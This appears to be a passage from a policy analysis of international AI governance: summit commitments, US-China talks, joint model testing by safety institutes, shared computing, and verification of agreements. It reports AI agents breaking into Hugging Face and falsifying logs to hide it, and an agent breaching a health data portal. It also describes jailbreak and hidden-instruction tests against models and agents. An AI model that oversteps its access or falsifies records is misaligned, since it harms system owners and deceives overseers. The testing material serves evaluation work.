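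Bucknall and colleagues' second example of states that "coordinate" on shared scientific assessments was a UN panel on AI, which had only been recommended at the time. The panel now exists and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel called its work a "collaborative effort", which is a fair description of experts producing one assessment together. The governments that receive the assessment can each draw their own conclusions, and if they do so without agreeing on a common goal, they are not even coordinating at that stage.

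### Standards

Work on international standards often starts as collaboration and becomes coordination. Bucknall and colleagues cite cryptographic standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which let countries work together on security frameworks while each kept its own secure systems. Drafting the standards was collaboration, since the participants shared a technical task and produced one text. Building systems to meet them was coordination, since each country could do this at home without showing the others how.

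The same could happen with AI incidents. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states might cooperate on a common definition of an "AI incident" so that their domestic monitoring systems are compatible. Experts from several countries could draft the definition jointly and test it on past cases. Each government would then write it into its own reporting rules and collect its own reports. If the governments later pooled the reports and analysed them together, they would be collaborating again. A law or treaty requiring each government to use the definition would not turn the parallel stage into collaboration, because an obligation does not change who works with whom.

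Drafting a standard is hard to distinguish from drafting a declaration, since the parties negotiate a single text in both cases. A declaration mainly records what the parties believe or intend, whereas a technical standard is a tool for other people to use, and writing one may require solving engineering problems. A set of general safety principles falls in between. Bucknall and colleagues are not consistent here either. They recommend shared AI protocols as a subject for "intergovernmental coordination", partly because the work is less technical, but describe the work on cryptographic standards as "international collaboration". They do not specify in their definitions how much technical work a negotiation must involve before it becomes a joint activity in its own right.

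A standard may also be less of a joint product than its origin in an international body suggests, because states and companies often use the process to advance their own interests. To prevent favouritism, a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used this rule to justify imposing certain standards on foreign companies in China. The standards came from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but Chinese actors had largely pushed them through and benefited from them. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception. Still, if one delegation writes a standard and the others merely fail to stop it, the result is one output with little joint work and perhaps no shared goal.

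### Sharing a technique in one direction

Suppose a government discovers a way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission and shares it with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues count unilateral sharing as cooperation when it also benefits the giver, as when the United States shared basic designs for nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union. Sharing the method should therefore count as either coordination or collaboration.

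Sharing a technique that prevents the copying of AI models fits neither definition well. If one government gives the technique to another but they have no common task, this is not collaboration. It is coordination if both acknowledge that preventing such copying is in their interest. But a government can also publish a technique without consulting anyone, and a rival can adopt it without saying so. The two then have compatible interests and similar safeguards, but neither has acknowledged or agreed to anything. Such sharing may reduce the danger just as much, but under a strict reading it is neither coordination nor collaboration, and therefore not cooperation.

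Sharing a technique becomes collaboration if the recipient's engineers cannot make it work on their own systems and the giver's engineers help adapt it, because the two teams then have a common task. If the recipient needs only a written explanation, the sharing remains one-way.

### Separate use of the same testing software

Inspect is an open-source software package for evaluating AI systems, so anyone may use and modify it. The British institute built and released it, and the American one, CAISI, has used it to test DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based chips and gave it tasks through an agent program built into Inspect. It set its own limits on how much text the model could process in each task, and reproduced one of the developer's published results to rule out errors in the set-up. It estimated that the most capable American models tend to lead the Chinese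 ones by roughly eight months.

CAISI chose the tasks and ran the tests, so this was not an Anglo-American evaluation, even though it used British software. CAISI could have continued with its copy of Inspect if the British institute had closed. By contrast, NIST describes the later assessment of Kimi K3 as a joint evaluation by both institutes. Institutes can also use common software when they do collaborate. The international network of institutes used Inspect and a Singaporean package, Project Moonshot, in a joint pilot test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that neither package was itself a product of international cooperation.

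Institutes that each use Inspect aren't necessarily coordinating either. When UK AISI released the software, it described open source as "a mechanism to coordinate more broadly", which is true in the everyday sense, because people who use the same tool can more easily compare and reuse each other's work. But the 2025 definition requires more than convergence. Two institutes coordinate if they agree to use Inspect so that their results will be comparable, and then test models separately. If each picks it only because it is free and works well, their results may be just as comparable, but they haven't coordinated. An outsider who sees only two reports that mention Inspect can't tell which happened.

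Maintaining the software is harder to classify. UK AISI asked users to try Inspect and send feedback. If institutes in two countries assigned engineers to develop it to a common plan, they would clearly be collaborating. If an American user reports a fault and a British engineer repairs it, they have also improved the same code together, though only briefly. The definitions set no minimum amount of joint work, so this could count as collaboration, but then so could almost any open-source project with users in more than one country.

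## Commitments that each party carries out alone

Coordination between governments usually takes four steps, each of which can fail. The parties agree on a text, each works out what the text requires of it, each acts under its own authority, and some report back.

Several governments might agree to act when an AI model poses a "severe" risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. Vague words like this are often the easiest for every delegation to accept, but each government then has to turn "severe" into a test. One may decide that a model poses a severe risk when it gives useful advice to a trained biologist, and another only when it can guide a beginner through the whole process. Both would be keeping the agreement as they understand it, but companies could freely sell in one country a model that the other restricts.

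The minister who signs a commitment may also lack the power to carry it out, which may require a new law, a budget, and successors who still care about it. Both Britain and the United States changed governments within eight months of the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Many agreements leave out reporting, so the other parties cannot tell whether a silent government has done nothing or has done a lot without announcing it. Governments that do report choose what to include, and if each defines "severe" in its own way, readers cannot compare the reports.

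### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit agreed on the wording and left nearly everything else to each government. On safety, they recognised that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps terrorists or other non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised that governments have a role in promoting credible outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed in their own jurisdictions, so this role requires nothing of countries without such developers.

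The ministers promised little, as their choice of verbs shows. They wrote that they "are committed" four times, each time about innovation, access to AI resources, education or technological progress. In the safety section they instead "recognize", "affirm", "aim" and "plan". They planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. Their firmest wording on risk comes near the end, where they "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports.

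The only deadline concerns thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The ministers planned to identify these with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Because this was only an ambition, a government that had produced nothing by then would not have broken a promise. The wording also doesn't require countries to adopt the same thresholds, so a ministry could satisfy it by settling on one with its own companies, without ever discussing it with another government.

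The UK government, which co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with South Korea, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Its web page for the summit statement refers to "concrete steps". As a host, it had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, and the statement's text supports a weaker reading.

The statement therefore adds almost no new obligations for signatories. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but those treaties already bind their members. The statement has no provision for governments to report on their progress or for anyone to check it.

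### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had accepted a more demanding text the day before. According to Longterm Wiki, they included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese government did not sign the ministerial statement, so on this occasion companies coordinated more widely than states did.

Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the summit in France. The main duties are these:

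- Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them.
- Explain how the company will keep risks within those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches them.
- In the extreme, refrain from developing or deploying a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.
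- Assign responsibility for all this inside the company, and tell the public how the company carries it out.

Companies may withhold information if disclosing it would increase the risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and disclosing it would do more harm than good. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also have to explain whether and how outsiders help assess the risks.

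The ministers and the companies both dealt with thresholds, but the companies promised to publish a document by a set date, so anyone can check whether a company has done so. The weakness is that each company sets the thresholds it promises to respect. A company that sets them very high can keep the commitment without ever having to hold back a model.

More companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. By that count, eight signatories had still not published a framework, the most basic item, ten months after the original deadline.

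The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the same twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, to specify the AI capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

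The criteria cover more than the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a score of 35 per cent does not mean that a company kept 35 per cent of its promises. For example, the commitments don't require numerical limits on risk. The missing conditions for a pause are more serious, because a company that has not decided when it would stop can hardly show that it is prepared to. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents rather than behaviour, and a company may ignore a good framework or act more carefully than a poor one suggests.

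A related promise provides some early evidence of whether companies keep their commitments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute the agreed access. OpenAI did provide such access for o1 later that year, so companies may keep a promise late, and an assessment made after six months can be too harsh.

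### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, added regular reporting to a voluntary code. In October 2023, its Hiroshima AI Process, which began that year under Japan's presidency, produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework through which these organisations can explain how they apply the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and SoftBank pledged to take part in the first round, and the OECD published the first twenty reports that spring.

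The reports come from companies and other organisations, not from the G7 governments. The questionnaire covers seven areas:

- how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- how its work serves wider human interests

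Governments and the OECD designed the questions together, but each organisation answers alone about its own practices.

A common questionnaire solves part of the reporting problem, because readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question. If one company describes tests by outside experts and the other mentions only its own staff, journalists or customers can ask why. Repeated reports would also show when a company drops a practice it once described.

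The OECD publishes the answers that organisations submit, but nobody audits them, and an organisation with embarrassing answers can choose not to take part. The participants are therefore likely to be more careful than developers in general, or at least more confident about how they will look. Companies report on their practices more regularly and in more detail under the OECD framework than under the Seoul commitments, but the framework sets no threshold at which a company has to stop.

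### The United States and China

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement of November 2024 contains one commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably give up little by making it, since few leaders would want a machine to make that decision. The meaning of "control" is not entirely clear. If a president has a few minutes to respond and sees only the information that an AI system has selected, he still makes the decision, but people could reasonably disagree about whether he controls it.

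Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on two standing arrangements at their Washington summit in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also announced a dialogue, a November round and an incident channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

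#### The incident channel

Under the planned US-China incident channel, each government would watch its own AI companies and warn the other of serious incidents. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as serious, and experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

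Two incidents from 2026 show how the choice of trigger affects what a state must disclose. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Under Triolo's trigger, Washington would probably have to tell Beijing about this, while under Chan's it would have to do so only if the damage was serious enough. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Triolo's trigger would not cover that incident because it happened in a third country, even though the same kind of agent might reach a Chinese portal next.

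Triolo also said that before the channel can work, each government needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it, because it can't pass on a warning it never receives. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and assign technical staff to handle them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

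Even a well-staffed channel works only if each government is willing to use it. If a runaway American system attacked a Chinese power grid, Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly that it was an accident, since Beijing might otherwise retaliate. Washington would have much less reason to report an incident that revealed a weakness or a secret ability, and Beijing might never learn that Washington had withheld an alert. The same channel can therefore involve either of Stein's problems, depending on the incident.

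#### The November exchanges

China and the United States do not seem to agree on how many times their AI dialogue has met. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, the first session took place in the United States in September under the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI as part of that month's trade consultations. But when a Bloomberg journalist asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the journalist to the responsible department without saying that the meeting had already happened, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

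American officials also differed in how optimistic they sounded about the talks. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that the two sides had heard each other's perspectives in technical-level conversations, but that there was nothing to announce. He called the matter "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

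Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua did not present this as a new agreement, and its account does not mention military AI.

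Bessent described a more specific result the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second rule is narrower, because an AI system that picks one target for one drone makes a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major operation.

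No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A Czech analysis, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. Armies could take either approach and still claim to keep humans involved.

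Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. If the two governments draft common rules and each enforces them at home, the guardrails will be coordination rather than collaboration, even though Trump called them "joint".

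The presidents discussed AI in November, but their meeting was not a session of the dialogue announced in September. UDN reported that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants. UDN's report does not establish that the session took place.

### Whether voluntary pledges change anything

Critics object that governments and companies sign voluntary pledges because they already intend to do what the pledges require. The companies' record partly supports this objection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so promising to publish one required little new from them. The ministerial statement is open to the same criticism, since a government could sign it and carry on with its existing plans.

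The other nine frameworks that METR counted appeared after the summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The timing is hard to explain unless the deadline had some effect, though the companies may also have wanted to reassure customers or prepare for European law. The pledge probably changed what these companies published, but there is much less evidence that it changed which models they built or released.

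Defenders of voluntary pledges also argue that they make later demands possible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a 2025 California law use safety frameworks of the kind companies promised in Seoul. Lawmakers could therefore require a document that several large companies had already shown they could write, and companies that had published one voluntarily would find it awkward to argue that this was impossible.

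A pledge can have the opposite effect if governments treat it as a substitute for law. When Computer Weekly asked the British department responsible for AI whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". This answered neither question, and by then companies had reportedly failed to give the access they had promised six months earlier.

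The argument about later demands is strongest for pledges that a party can visibly fail to keep. An investor or legislator can ask one of the eight remaining companies why it has no framework, but it is difficult to ask a minister why her country has not fulfilled an ambition to develop proposals for consideration. Outsiders can also follow up on the incident channel more easily than on the "joint guardrails", because they can at least ask who staffs it.

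Governments may still benefit from talks that produce no such obligation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that the two countries' relations allow, but he thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence in the other. Officials who have met to discuss testing methods may find it easier to interpret an alert from the other side, even if neither government has promised to change its tests.

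## Testing and research that parties carry out together

Joint testing is currently the most visible way for states to share their capacity to evaluate AI, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* A shared computing cluster or laboratory would bring their work closer together, but it would cost more, take longer to set up and require the states to decide who controls it.

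### How a joint test works

The institutes first need a basis for working together, which for the British and American institutes was their memorandum of April 2024. They also need a model to test. They can choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or ask a developer for access to a model it keeps private. In the memorandum, the two institutes planned to test a publicly accessible model, and they went further when they tested o1 before its release.

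The testers then choose the tasks. Published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) let outsiders repeat the test, but the answers may be in a model's training data. Private tasks reduce that risk and can imitate a particular kind of misuse. To test o1, the British institute used 32 private hacking challenges and 15 public ones.

Partners can all run the same test to see whether they get the same result. They can also divide different tests among themselves to complete more in the same time, but then nobody checks anyone else's figures. A third arrangement, which suits tests in many languages, is for one institute to run the model while the others prepare the tasks and grade the answers.

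A model that fails because of a software fault can look just like one that lacks the ability, so testers have to check their own set-up for faults. In the o1 test, staff tried early versions of the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and reviewed the results by hand. They corrected the prompts and virtual environments, ran the full tests, found and corrected more faults, and ran everything again.

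If the partners' results differ, they compare their settings and, if necessary, their code and the records of what the model did. Finally, they decide what to publish. After the o1 test, the British institute withheld its results on biology. OpenAI acknowledged the tests in its *o1 system card* (2024) but left out the results.

### The o1 test of December 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 in three domains and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the hacking scores in the table, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

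| Domain | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public challenges: o1 solved 45%, the best earlier model 35% | 47 challenges: on those for technical people without security training, o1 solved 79%, the best earlier model 90% |
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions on practical research: o1 did worse than human experts in four of five categories and about as well in reading tables | Not published |
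| Software and AI development | Nine tasks in improving a machine-learning model: o1 scored 48%, the best earlier model 49%, where 100% is the best human result | 14 tasks: o1 scored 50% on software, 2% on machine learning and 57% on general reasoning; the best earlier models scored 67%, 2% and 58% |

Overall, o1 was about as capable as models already on the market. The main exception was the American hacking test, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. The British institute warned that it had too little time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities.

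In the "joint test" of o1, each institute ran and wrote up its own tests. The institutes discussed methods and findings, used the same basic design for the software that turned o1 into an agent, and published a single report. The American team also built its hacking agents on Inspect, the British software. Both institutes published scores for hacking and software, but they used different tasks, so the American 45 per cent and the British 79 per cent do not measure the same thing. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also reviewed records of what the models had done in the American hacking challenges.

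Neither institute repeated the other's tests to confirm the results. The joint report also gives inconsistent scores for o1 on British challenges for people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, with 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results.

### The pilot exercise of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had completed a more basic exercise a few weeks earlier, in which several institutes ran the same tests. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024, and their experts met every week. They deliberately used old benchmarks that were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about testing together rather than about Llama.

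Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The reading score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
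| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code and output logs, reviewed the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write while reasoning. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

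The disagreement over reading had a different cause. The teams had deliberately chosen different instructions for the model. The American team asked it to reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave it simple instructions and did not ask for reasoning, and Singapore also gave it four examples. None of these choices was a mistake, so the teams could only report the range of scores and explain how each team had got its own.

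Such differences would matter a lot if governments based decisions on the scores. Suppose several governments agree to restrict any model that scores above 80 on a test of some dangerous ability. With a spread like the one in the reading test, the United States would restrict the model and the other two would not, even though all three had tested it honestly. A shared threshold is therefore of limited use unless the parties also agree on how hard testers should try to get a model to perform well.

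Only the American institute ran the model on the third benchmark, which covers general knowledge in fourteen languages. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the institute had given it worked examples only in English. The network's members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### The exercises of 2025

The network took up this suggestion in its second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from eight countries and the EU tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts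 to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Another model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then graded them independently. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up changed the results.

The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automatic grader could easily miss this, and Adan and colleagues report that the grading model's ratings differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers.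 Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because they rest on a single run per language, few graders and translations that did not always suit the local culture.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants; the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

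The tests for fraud and leaks gave each of two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real harm could result. Some requests were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for instance if a user asked it to post a list of messages and one contained a password. The better model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, so not every failure means that it did harm.

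The grading models' verdicts differed from those of human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the language. In one task a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and debugging can't settle such questions. The French institute found one avoidable problem in the instructions, which required the grading models to identify the type of task even though the testers already knew it. The institute wrote simpler instructions.

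The hacking tests came closest to a controlled experiment. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models with identical settings, and then each changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the amount of text the model could process. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the results, and most changes in settings made little difference. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output. Allowing either model more than about a million tokens (short pieces of text) brought almost no benefit.

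Small differences in method mattered more in the pilot, where they moved the scores by several points. The pilot's mathematics scores diverged because of how software read the answers and because some limits cut the model's reasoning short, while the hacking tests gave the models far more room than they could use. Institutes therefore need to agree on some settings much more urgently than on others, and they can identify those settings faster by dividing the experiments among themselves.

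Some participants had more control than others. Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading instructions. The grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

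National wealth doesn't fully explain this division, since Canada has no recorded model runs either. The records may be incomplete, and some institutes may have preferred a smaller role. Still, an institute whose only work was writing tasks and grading answers may be unable to repeat the test on new models.

### Changed mandates and the work of 2026

The network took its present name, NAAIMES for short, after its ten members met in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise that the network had published by October 2026.

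In 2026 the network instead published guidance. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), dated 24 July, describes it as help for outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. NAAIMES (2026) based it on an American guide from NIST and added advice on bringing out a model's full abilities. The guidance also covers record-keeping and common faults in testing software, which had caused trouble in the pilot.

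After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI listed several questions the members had not settled, including how much evaluators should reveal about their tests and how closely their reports should all follow one template. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as dangerous biological data or successful jailbreaks.

The American institute has played a smaller part in the network's exercises over time. It helped lead the pilot, contributed only to the analysis of hacking results in the second exercise, and did not take part in the third, which took place the month after the Commerce Department re-established it as CAISI. Its role had already shrunk before then, so the new mandate may not fully explain its absence. CAISI stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, and the third exercise used its version of a hacking benchmark.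 In February 2026 CAISI wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement.

The British institute changed its name on 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. It led the hacking tests in both of that year's joint exercises, so the new name did not end its work with other countries.

The two institutes have also continued to test models together, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The work took the same form as their test of o1, but Chinese officials might reasonably see it as two allies assessing a competitor. Joint testing among allies can therefore grow without bringing rivals closer together.

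### Shared clusters and laboratories

When Singapore ran the models for everyone else, the network in effect used Singapore's equipment as a shared facility. A jointly owned computing cluster would give the other members a formal say in how it is used. An international laboratory would also have its own staff and research programme. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva.

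Such projects differ in who could join and what they would do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside international bodies modelled on those for nuclear weapons. It also predicts that the institutes will move from testing into other kinds of safety research and will need secure systems for exchanging data. If so, states could create a joint laboratory by expanding their joint tests instead of starting with a treaty.

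Pooling is easiest to justify for equipment that each party needs only occasionally. If ten institutes each needed 1,000 specialised chips for one month a year and bought their own, they would need 10,000 chips in total, all idle for eleven months of the year. By taking turns, they could share 1,000 chips and still have two months to spare. The saving shrinks if they all want to test the same new model in the week it appears, which is quite likely.

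Institutes could rent computing power instead, but they would depend on whoever provides it. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that all relied on temporary resources. One had to combine five short-term sources, including credits from AI and cloud companies. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but no documented computing cluster of its own. A shared cluster could give such institutes steadier access, and they would not need to ask a company for the computing power to test its products.

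ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a useful comparison because rivals are building it together. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a case of rivals sharing costs and technical difficulties too great for any one of them. They add that it is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it.

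A delay of that length would be far worse in AI. OpenAI had only just been founded nine years before the o1 test. A laboratory that opened nine years late would probably have equipment and research plans designed for systems that nobody used any more, and companies would have built new ones in the meantime.

But ITER's record does not show that shared ownership alone causes such delays. Its members are building a machine that nobody has built before, and they make many of the parts themselves, so one late delivery can delay the rest. An AI cluster is mostly equipment that suppliers already sell, and it can start running before it is complete. The objection is therefore stronger against a new laboratory, whose members must agree on a site, a director and a research programme, than against a modest cluster for testing.

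Pooling computers saves money only if it replaces national spending. Governments will probably keep their own computers for work they want to hide from partners, and would then pay for both those and the shared ones. Members may also be tempted to contribute less than their share, since they can read any published findings without paying for them.

Control is likely to be the hardest problem. Somebody has to decide which model to test first, who may use the machines and whether to publish an embarrassing result. The host country could also cut off access. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. A laboratory could put these rights in its founding agreement, but the countries paying most of the bill might not accept them.

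Rival members would also have to agree on who may use the chips. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to protect the US lead in AI. A cluster open to Chinese researchers would give them some of the access those rules are meant to deny. Fusion research poses less of a problem because commercial fusion power is still some way off, while a company can use a new AI technique within weeks. A jointly run cluster therefore seems more realistic among allies, at least at first.

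Governments could avoid some of these difficulties by reserving time for one another on computers they already own. They would need no new site and could begin quickly. However, the owner could withdraw access whenever relations worsened, and an institute without its own cluster would still depend on someone else's.

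## What can be verified under each form

When states coordinate, each has to check activity in another country, often inside buildings it cannot enter. If two governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size, each needs to know what the other is training in its data centres. When states collaborate, their staff see the shared work directly, but not what a partner does elsewhere.

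Two states could run a flawless joint test of a model while one of them secretly trained a far more dangerous one. Joint work therefore can't replace monitoring in agreements that a party is tempted to break. Stein thought monitoring was essential to such agreements.

### From a pledge to a checkable claim

An inspector could not tell whether a government had kept a pledge "to develop advanced AI responsibly", even with better instruments, access to every laboratory and a record of every training run, because almost any conduct fits the pledge.

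A checkable version might read:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, nobody on our territory will use more than 10^27 operations to train any one AI model. By 31 January we will declare every site with more than 5,000 advanced AI chips, and we will admit inspectors to any declared site within 72 hours of a request.

An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and developers often measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations. The new wording sets a quantity, a place and a period, and specifies what evidence the other side may collect. The parties would still have to define "advanced AI chip" and decide whether training an existing model further counts as starting a new one.

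Computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer with better methods could stay under a limit on computing power and still produce a more dangerous model than a competitor who exceeded it. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a state had respected the limit without learning whether its models were safe.

States may also choose a limit for reasons that have little to do with what inspectors can measure. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the figure to 150 because the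 Pentagon insisted. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose 150 mainly because it disrupted their own weapons programme least.

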